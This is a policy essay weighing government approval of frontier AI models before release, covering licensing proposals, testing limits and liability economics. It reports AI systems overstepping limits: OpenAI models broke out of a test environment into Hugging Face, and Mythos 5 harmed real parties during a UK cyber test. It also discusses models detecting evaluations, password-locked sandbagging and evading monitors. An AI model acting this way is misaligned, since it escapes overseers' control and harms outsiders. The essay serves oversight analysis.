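# Government Approval of AI Products Before Deployment: Is It Sound Policy?

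## What government approval before deployment means

Pre-deployment approval means that a company may not release a product until a government body permits it. In the United States, a drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. Software companies generally face no such requirement. Since 2023, a changing group of legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies has proposed such a rule for the most powerful AI models, and an equally mixed group has opposed it.

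An AI developer already judges whether to release a product. Government approval adds a second judgement, which is useful only if the approver errs less than the developer would alone, or errs less harmfully. The approver can err by allowing a product whose harms outweigh its benefits, or by blocking or delaying one whose benefits outweigh its harms. It reviews only products that developers want to release, so it cannot get a good product released if an over-cautious company has shelved it. The direct benefit of approval comes from stopping bad releases, but approval also stops some good ones and delays those it allows.

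Whether government approval does more good than harm depends heavily on the size of the worst harm it could prevent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers want to release 20 models, of which 19 would each do 10 units of good and one would do 100 units of harm. An agency catches the bad one (a gain of 100), wrongly refuses nine good ones (a loss of 90) and delays the other ten long enough to lose a tenth of their value (a loss of 10). The net benefit is zero. If the bad model would do 50 times as much harm, the same agency, making the same mistakes, would produce a net gain of 4,900 units. Much of the disagreement over AI approval arises because people who fear a catastrophe from one bad release will accept many wrongful refusals, while people who expect ordinary software problems will not. The example also assumes that the agency can recognise the bad model, which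 takes skill at testing as well as legal power.

Incentives matter because the evidence about a new model is rarely clear, and whoever decides an unclear case tends to decide it in their own interest. A developer does not pay for all the damage its product may do. Economists call the unpaid part an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to make, sell or buy the product. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they bought nothing from the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that did most to set out the academic case for licensing, starts from this problem. But officials do not personally bear this harm either, and they have careers and political superiors to think about. They also deal every week with the firms they regulate. One possible result is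 regulatory capture, in which regulation drifts towards the interests of the industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's.

Most proposals cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model once more capable ones appear. Anderljung and colleagues instead based their definition on danger, covering highly capable general models that *could* have abilities posing severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because a rule has to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first proxy.

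### From liability to prior permission

Governments have many options short of approval. The lightest is to let the developer decide whether to release a product and have the courts deal with any harm afterwards. American law treats publishing this way. Daniel Castro points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the law of defamation or fraud applies after publication, and no office clears the text first. For AI, the difficulty is making the right party pay. Lorica (2026), who is himself cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* how a court would separate a flaw in the model from a mistake by the company that built an application on it, and how an insurer would price a risk with so little history.

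A stricter approach is to make developers publish what they do about safety. California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. Outsiders can then hold a company to its own framework. The law does not require them to test anything, though. Outside audits are optional, and a developer must disclose only whether it used one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

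In voluntary testing, officials examine the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to block a release.

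Under mandatory testing, developers cannot refuse to let an evaluator in. Illinois adopted such a requirement in 2026 with S.B. 315, which obliges frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators in New York and California included similar requirements in bills but later removed them, in New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. A government veto over deployment would likely meet even more resistance than outside testing has.

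A power to block or withdraw a model lets officials act on test results. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the authority to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A bill by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would leave the decision to judges. Licensed private verifiers would examine the most powerful models, and if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

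The strictest form of approval requires permission before every release, as is the rule for new drugs. If the government only has the power to block releases, a model goes out unless officials stop it, so an understaffed agency will miss problems. When permission is required, the model has to wait until officials approve it, and the same agency delays releases. People on both sides of the debate call both arrangements "approval", which makes some of them sound further apart than they are.

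### Where four governments stand in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute requiring approval of AI models. It relies on CAISI's agreements, a June 2026 executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and state laws such as those of California and Illinois. The European Union does not require permission before general-purpose models go on the market, but it can investigate them and order their withdrawal. The United Kingdom also has no approval law for general-purpose models, and its AI Security Institute tests those that developers agree to share. China comes closest to requiring prior permission. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion.

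The AI Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, so older accounts of the Act give the wrong dates for them. These rules are the part of the Act closest to product approval because a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling, though it often carries out the assessment itself. For stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

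The Commission's powers over frontier models are in force but new. Officials can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. In the same report, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The power to withdraw a model is of little use if officials learn of incidents that way. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning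 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The licensing proposal from 2023 to May 2026

The American debate began with a request from the industry. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that his first reform would be a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. In his written testimony, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, he asked the government only to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, asked for a safety review like the FDA's.

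Anderljung and colleagues published their paper that July. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that contributors do not necessarily agree with every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models need their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and models spread quickly, which lets users get around safeguards. They concluded that regulation needs safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement. The options for enforcement included licensing and a supervisory authority that could punish violations. They worried about both overregulating and moving too slowly. The paper is often remembered as a call for licensing, which somewhat overstates its position.

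In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined legislation based on the idea. According to Inside Privacy's summary, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would run the licensing system and could audit applicants. Congress did not enact it.

The political mood then turned against regulation. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and called prior government approval of models "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power. That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened with a call to remove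 "red tape and onerous regulation".

Anthropic's Mythos model brought government approval back into discussion. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but restricted access to it, because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, across every major operating system. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives to discuss it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order under which models that create such vulnerabilities would reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

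The idea lasted about three weeks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The draft order that followed was voluntary for developers, and President Trump still cancelled it an hour before the signing because it might slow innovation, Tech Policy Press reported. But Mythos had changed the argument, because advocates of licensing, who in 2023 had relied on forecasts of what models might one day do, could by May 2026 point to a model that its own maker had held back.

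### Three positions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of giving the government power to block AI releases. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026 alongside a legislative proposal from the company, uses the FAA as its model. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release on those grounds only, with protections against political favouritism. Testing would be mandatory, but a model would not necessarily need government approval before release. Amodei now wants to go beyond the transparency laws he used to favour. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules would have missed them and produced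 paperwork.

By November, Amodei also wanted evaluators stationed inside companies and limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, though he still rejected a general pause (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but Third Way, a centrist think tank, also wants every new frontier model to pass an independent evaluation before launch.

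Amodei's rivals agree with him on outside testing but disagree about who should make the final decision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Altman proposes an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the three plans, gives a reason for suspicion. Certification requires lawyers and security teams, which the largest developers already have and start-ups lack. This concern about regulatory capture applies even if all three men are sincere. Altman has kept his 2025 view of approval itself. In June 2026 he urged Congress to pay for more government testing and to reject any requirement of federal sign-off, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

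Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, thinks requiring approval is a mistake. He argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political and developers compete on their standing with officials. He adds that models take months to develop while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, and that foreign models will be available online whatever the U.S. government decides. He would prefer more funding for CAISI and repairs to the insecure software that makes hacking easy.

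The FAA comparison is a problem for Amodei's case, and he partly concedes this in the same essay when he warns that the FDA, where a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years, will become a bottleneck when AI speeds up medicine. Castro's argument about foreign models is weaker for cyber risks, because a delay of a few months helps if defenders use it to patch their systems. That is why Third Way wants operators of critical infrastructure to get new models first.

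Others share Castro's conclusion. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a presidential veto will push the new Congress towards light-touch rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any choke point becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and cites Beijing as a place where light rules became a bottleneck.

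The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts much of that warning but still wants the government to have the power. Its August 2026 article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the White House already decides which frontier models are released, without a statute and in near-total secrecy. Under such a system, a president could in principle give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. The article wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It allows that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of public rules, which puts it closer to Castro than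 to the White House on that point.

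## How an approval process works and what it can test

An approval law would have to settle which models it covers, what evidence developers must supply and when officials may refuse. Two proposals address these questions in detail. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval system, adapted from the way the FAA certifies a new aircraft design. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would supervise a model from the planning stage onwards, and the company would need its approval to begin each new phase. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's June essay, takes a lighter approach. Developers would test their own models, publish the results and bring in outside evaluators, and a government agency could act on the findings. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, so it could benefit where the framework leaves companies discretion.

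### Which models need approval

No one knows what a model can do when officials have to decide whether it needs approval, so both proposals start with the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *Certified Safe* would have companies report their plans, and any model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations would enter the approval process. Anthropic sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, but its rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

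Training computation is a convenient measure. A company can estimate it in advance and would struggle to hide it, because few data centres can handle training on this scale. It is also a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, but it becomes less reliable over time. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. Over four years, these trends together would make the same performance 64 × 4 = 256 times cheaper. The paper also cites a slightly more cautious forecast, in which matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030, down from over $150 million in 2024.

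A fixed threshold therefore eventually misses small models that can do what only large ones could when officials chose it. If officials keep lowering it, they will eventually impose a process designed for the largest companies on anyone with a few chips. *Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to approval as shallow, deep or blurry, and rates this one deep, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on the problem.

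Anthropic's exemption for smaller companies keeps the agency's workload down but widens the gap, since a start-up that reached a dangerous level of ability cheaply would be exempt. Advocates answer that officials can adjust the rules. Anthropic wants them to review the criteria every year and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make sense. *Certified Safe* would let the agency call in smaller models with unusual designs, and would require only simple reporting from less risky projects. These changes are sensible, but with a threshold based on abilities, officials would have to test a model to learn whether its developer must submit it for testing. A short screening test might be enough for most mid-sized models.

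### Before and during training

*Certified Safe* proposes that companies should need permission to train a large model. A company's application would describe the design and the data, give a timetable, list safety measures and name data centres secure enough to prevent theft of the model. The company would also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. It would then test the unfinished model at those points, while agency staff checked the results and inspected the sites. If the model performed better than predicted, the company would have to revise its predictions and might have to tighten security. The agency could also halt training, for instance if the model matched the best existing model a third of the way through training.

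Advocates propose these early checks to address a serious weakness in any rule that applies only at release. Companies use their models internally before they sell them, and a model can do damage at that stage. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, where a rule about public release would not have applied.

*Certified Safe* treats internal use as a kind of deployment that needs its own approval. This requirement is hard to enforce, because a company could copy the model as soon as the supervised training run ended and secretly give the copy to its engineers. *Certified Safe* rates this as another deep problem, and its main remedy is to protect and reward whistleblowers. Its example is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. American regulators learned the truth when an employee disobeyed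 instructions and told them.

Anthropic's framework has no approval step before training or internal use. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, covering all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Anthropic already publishes such reports, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. The framework would not legally require such a review, so the public might learn of a dangerous internal model months after staff had started using it.

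Approval before training also has drawbacks. Officials would be judging forecasts instead of a finished product, and they would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first law might cover only release, with approval for training to follow once models become more attractive to thieves. That time has probably come, because a model with the hacking skills of Mythos is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

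### What the developer has to prove

In *Certified Safe*, the company and the agency draw up a list of requirements and a plan for testing each one while the model is in training. The FAA works this way. One of its rules requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds requirements for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Engineers can test every requirement, and decades of accidents and near misses support the FAA's belief that an aircraft that meets them all is safe to fly.

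Drugs are also well suited to testing, because a medicine has a stated use, a dose and a patient. Researchers can give it to some people and not to others, then count the recoveries and side effects. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell, and more than 100 people died. The company had skipped an obvious test, for toxicity. When an outside laboratory ran one, it found diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. In 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

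A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will ask of it. It may draft a contract for one customer and probe a hospital's network for another. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, whom *Certified Safe* quotes, argue that approval regulation operates in "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", which is a poor match for AI. *Certified Safe* rates the challenge of writing a complete list of requirements as deep, and calls it perhaps the most threatening of all.

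Anthropic's framework deals with this by requiring a developer to assess only the four dangers in Amodei's essay: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The developer does not have to show that a model is safe in general. That makes the work manageable, and it gives officials no grounds to refuse a model over, say, its political opinions. But a fifth kind of catastrophe would escape review until someone added it to the list. Regulators in many fields have made this mistake, assuming that future harms will resemble past ones. Anthropic expects the list to change as people learn more, though this helps only if the first sign of a new danger is a minor incident.

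Even for these four risks, the evidence is closer to a legal argument than to a laboratory measurement. The framework requires each developer to publish a document explaining how it evaluates risks and decides what to release, and to certify every year that it has followed this document. A "system card" accompanies each significant new model and summarises its abilities and test results. The six-monthly risk report gives an overall judgement.

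The August report shows what officials would have to read. Anthropic supports its assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, with eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An inspector can measure a climb gradient, but an official reading this report must decide whether to accept a chain of reasoning in which one faulty step could undermine the conclusion.

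*Certified Safe* points out that safety engineers have used structured arguments of this kind for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that evidence can support. This makes weak assumptions easier to find, but it cannot provide the long record of failures from which railway engineers learn which assumptions tend to be wrong.

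### What outside tests can show

Developers benefit from favourable results, so both proposals would have someone else check those results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. This is overstated, because the American and British governments also test models, but participation is voluntary for companies in both countries.

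Under Anthropic's framework, the outside evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and could question the company. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic also concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

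In *Certified Safe*, the agency does more of the checking itself. Its staff watch some of the company's tests, repeat a sample without telling the company which ones, and build a private collection of tests. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, is already moving toward private testing. It will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

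Even with better tests, an agency could show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a well-defended computer, for example, the testers may have prompted it in the wrong way. *Certified Safe* gives the example of "chain of thought", a technique in which the user prompts a model to reason step by step. When researchers discovered it, sufficiently capable models immediately became better at many tasks, although nobody had changed the models. If an agency had approved one of them the week before, its test results would have been out of date.

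Tests of a model's safeguards have a similar limit. Suppose a model wrongly complies with a dangerous request with probability p. It will refuse n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if a model refuses all 1,000 such requests in a test, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 failures. Real attackers are a harder test because they choose their requests to get past the safeguards, and they may need to succeed only once.

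Advocates respond by assuming the worst. *Certified Safe* would have testers use the best known methods for drawing out a model's abilities, including retraining it if customers will be able to do the same. It would also require a "safety buffer" during training, meaning protections strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the company expects. A buffer covers small errors in that forecast, but it protects less well against a sudden jump in abilities, which is one of the dangers that led people to propose approval.

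Good behaviour in tests has also become weaker evidence, because models can often tell when they are being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, argues that outsiders need "white-box" access, which would let them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. They could then look for unstated awareness of testing. *Certified Safe* would give the agency such access. Anthropic's framework promises evaluators access to the models but does not specify what kind, and a statute should specify it.

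A dishonest company could also submit one model and sell another. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it imitates a weaker one until it receives the password. An agency would need a way to prove that the model it watched in training is the same one it tested and the one customers use. *Certified Safe* suggests hardware checks on training data and computation, but does not consider the problem solved. It does give a reason to expect most companies to behave. A frontier model goes out of date within about a year, so a developer caught cheating would face a stricter review of its next model just when it needed a quick decision.

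### The decision to release

In *Certified Safe*, a board of agency officials and independent experts decides whether to approve the model once the tests are complete. If the model doesn't meet a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or accept a narrower release. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so many companies would probably choose the narrower release, much as Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April. Approval comes with a document that lists the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal. The document may also require emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring or better security.

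The board would have no formula to rely on. For the FAA to license a rocket launch, the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast must not exceed 0.0001, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. *Certified Safe* mentions an alternative standard, under which developers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and the remaining risk must fall below a clearly unacceptable level. Both requirements depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them.

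Anthropic would allow much less discretion. An agency could act if a developer failed to complete or publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One optional restriction would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, and another would make it go to court for every remedy. The remedies include fines and a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

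Anthropic proposes civil penalties that rise with a company's worldwide annual revenue and with repeated violations, but it does not propose a percentage. Linking penalties to revenue makes sense, since a fixed fine large enough to trouble a company that earns billions could bankrupt a smaller one. But a penalty for a missing report helps prevent a catastrophe only if it is large enough to change what the company does beforehand.

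The framework's weak point is timing. A developer publishes the system card when it releases the model, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which could be several months old. As drafted, the framework does not require the company to wait for the evaluator or the agency, so a dangerous model could reach the public before any outsider had finished examining it. The agency might then order the company to restrict the model, which is feasible while it runs on the company's own computers. *Certified Safe* avoids this problem by requiring every covered model to wait for approval, even though this delays release. Anthropic presents its framework as a possible starting point that legislators could tighten as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced.

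### Monitoring and fresh review

Approval in *Certified Safe* does not expire, but the agency continues to monitor the model. It works with the developer to retest the model using the newest methods, collects reports of harm and near misses in a central database, and inspects the company's sites. It can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the approval. Advocates see this oversight as the way to handle discoveries like chain of thought, which raise a model's abilities after release. Monitoring may become harder, though. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

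Changes to the model are harder to handle, because developers continually retrain their products to fix faults and block new forms of misuse. If each repair needed full approval, a dangerous flaw might go unfixed while officials reviewed the repair. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer notify the agency of such repairs and keep the model on sale, while evaluators repeat some of the tests if the change is significant. Anthropic would require a new system card when a model is "materially more capable" than its predecessors in one of the four risk areas, or when the developer materially weakens its safeguards. A company could make many small changes, none of them material on its own. The risk report would reveal some of their combined effect, since it must discuss material changes in abilities over the previous six months.

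Developers would have to report serious incidents sooner. Anthropic would give them 15 days to tell the government about the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The same deadline would apply if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Fifteen days seems long for a stolen model with strong hacking skills, because the thieves could use it for two weeks before officials knew to warn anyone.

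### Models that nobody submits

A foreign developer with no American business has little reason to apply for American approval. If it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. This is the strongest part of Castro's objection. An agency also cannot recall an American open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

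For American models, advocates have a good answer in *Certified Safe*, which would set separate requirements for open release and have testers try retraining the model as an attacker might. The developer would in effect have to show that the model is acceptable without its safeguards. Approval before release is worth more for an open model than for one its developer can switch off, because a mistake can't be corrected after open release. But requiring approval would probably also stop some useful open models, and it would do nothing about equally capable ones from abroad.

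Governments can at least test foreign models without waiting for an application. Axios notes that CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such tests can warn companies and agencies about what a model can do, but only after it is in circulation. Anthropic's fallback is to make society harder to attack. Half of its framework concerns measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new disease outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic admits that it has less to offer against loss of control and automated AI research. For those two risks, approval is hardest to replace and also hardest to extend to foreign developers without an international agreement.

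### The government's testers

Officials in Washington and London already do some of this work, on a smaller scale and without the power to refuse a release. Besides its agreements with the five American developers and its study of DeepSeek, CAISI has worked with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. Together they produced DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, hence the extra "S", and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

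The US center for AI safety looks far too small to run an approval system. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Outsiders also have trouble judging its methods. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. A bill from Representative Obernolte would give the center a basis in law and authorise funding for it. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

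Established regulators work on a different scale. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. The FDA oversees about 30,000 medical products, and its 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for their safety. *Certified Safe* argues that an AI regulator could manage with much less, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and each releases a new generation every one or two years. Releases have since come faster than that. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by early August the British government had published findings on Mythos 5.

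Money alone would not solve the staffing problem. According to a 2020 survey cited in *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with doctorates in AI worked in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders. The agency could hire academics as consultants or ask trusted developers to supply automated tests, but using developers' tests would leave part of the checking to the companies.

Britain has the more substantial operation. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Even so, one of its tests went badly wrong in 2026. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network,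 with internet access on and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The AI Security Institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was ready to resume most testing about eight weeks after publishing its report on the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because British testing is voluntary, developers could keep releasing models during the pause. If the law had required a government cyber test before each release, officials would have had to delay every new frontier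 model for those weeks or let some through without the test.

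## Why developers invest in safety, and when they invest too little

Developers would test their models even if no government did, because an unsafe product is bad for business. Customers can switch to a competitor, engineers can resign, victims can sue, insurers can raise premiums and investors can sell their shares. Government approval is worthwhile only for harms that these pressures are too weak to prevent.

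Customers push hardest for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves. The economist Steven Shavell explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), that buyers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a riskier one. The seller then has the right incentive to make it safe, even without legal pressure. A bank buying a model to handle its accounts is fairly close to this case, because it can test the model itself and drop a supplier whose model leaks data. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

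Employees may push developers toward safety more than customers do, because they see problems that outsiders cannot and many of them worry about harm to strangers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told an all-hands meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In the weeks before, staff had resigned and warnings from former researchers had gone viral. Investors are a less reliable source of pressure, because although they lose money when a scandal drives customers away, they can't lose more than the price of their shares, however much damage the company does.

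Liability law gives a company a reason to care about people who never bought its product. Let x be the amount a company spends on precautions, h the harm an accident would cause, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The expected total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the precautions that minimize the cost to society. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts think reasonable. As Shavell explains, a company will then take reasonable care but may still do too much of the risky activity, because courts judge how carefully it acted and rarely ask whether it should have acted at all. He mentions research and development as conduct that a negligence standard has trouble covering. An AI developer could avoid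 liability by following every accepted precaution and still train models that were not worth the risk.

Insurance preserves these incentives only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. The premium then equals p(x)h, and carelessness costs the company as much as it would without insurance. Insurers that can't observe care usually sell only partial cover, which leaves the company with some reason to be careful but not enough. AI is closer to this second situation because, as Lorica points out, insurers have little history to work with. A company that could never pay the full bill for a catastrophe also has little reason to insure against the part it would escape anyway. A law could make insurance compulsory, but private insurers would probably refuse to cover the worst cases in full.

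### The release decision

A simple model shows where the pressures fail. Suppose a firm gains G from releasing a product and society as a whole, including the firm and its customers, gains B. With probability p the release leads to a disaster that costs H. Courts make the firm pay, but it cannot pay more than A. If the firm cares only about money, it releases the product when

G > p × min(H, A),

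where min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. Society gains from the release only when

B > p × H.

In an invented example, G is $2 billion, B is $6 billion, p is 1%, H is $1 trillion and A is $100 billion. The firm expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which leaves it a net gain of $1 billion. Society expects harm of 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which leaves it a net loss of $4 billion. Even managers who fully understand the risk would release the product at any probability of disaster below 2%, although society benefits only below 0.6%.

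The limit on what the firm can pay also reduces its spending on safety. If further testing would cut p from 1% to 0.5%, expected harm would fall by $5 billion, but the firm would save only $500 million. The firm would therefore spend at most $500 million on tests worth $5 billion to society.

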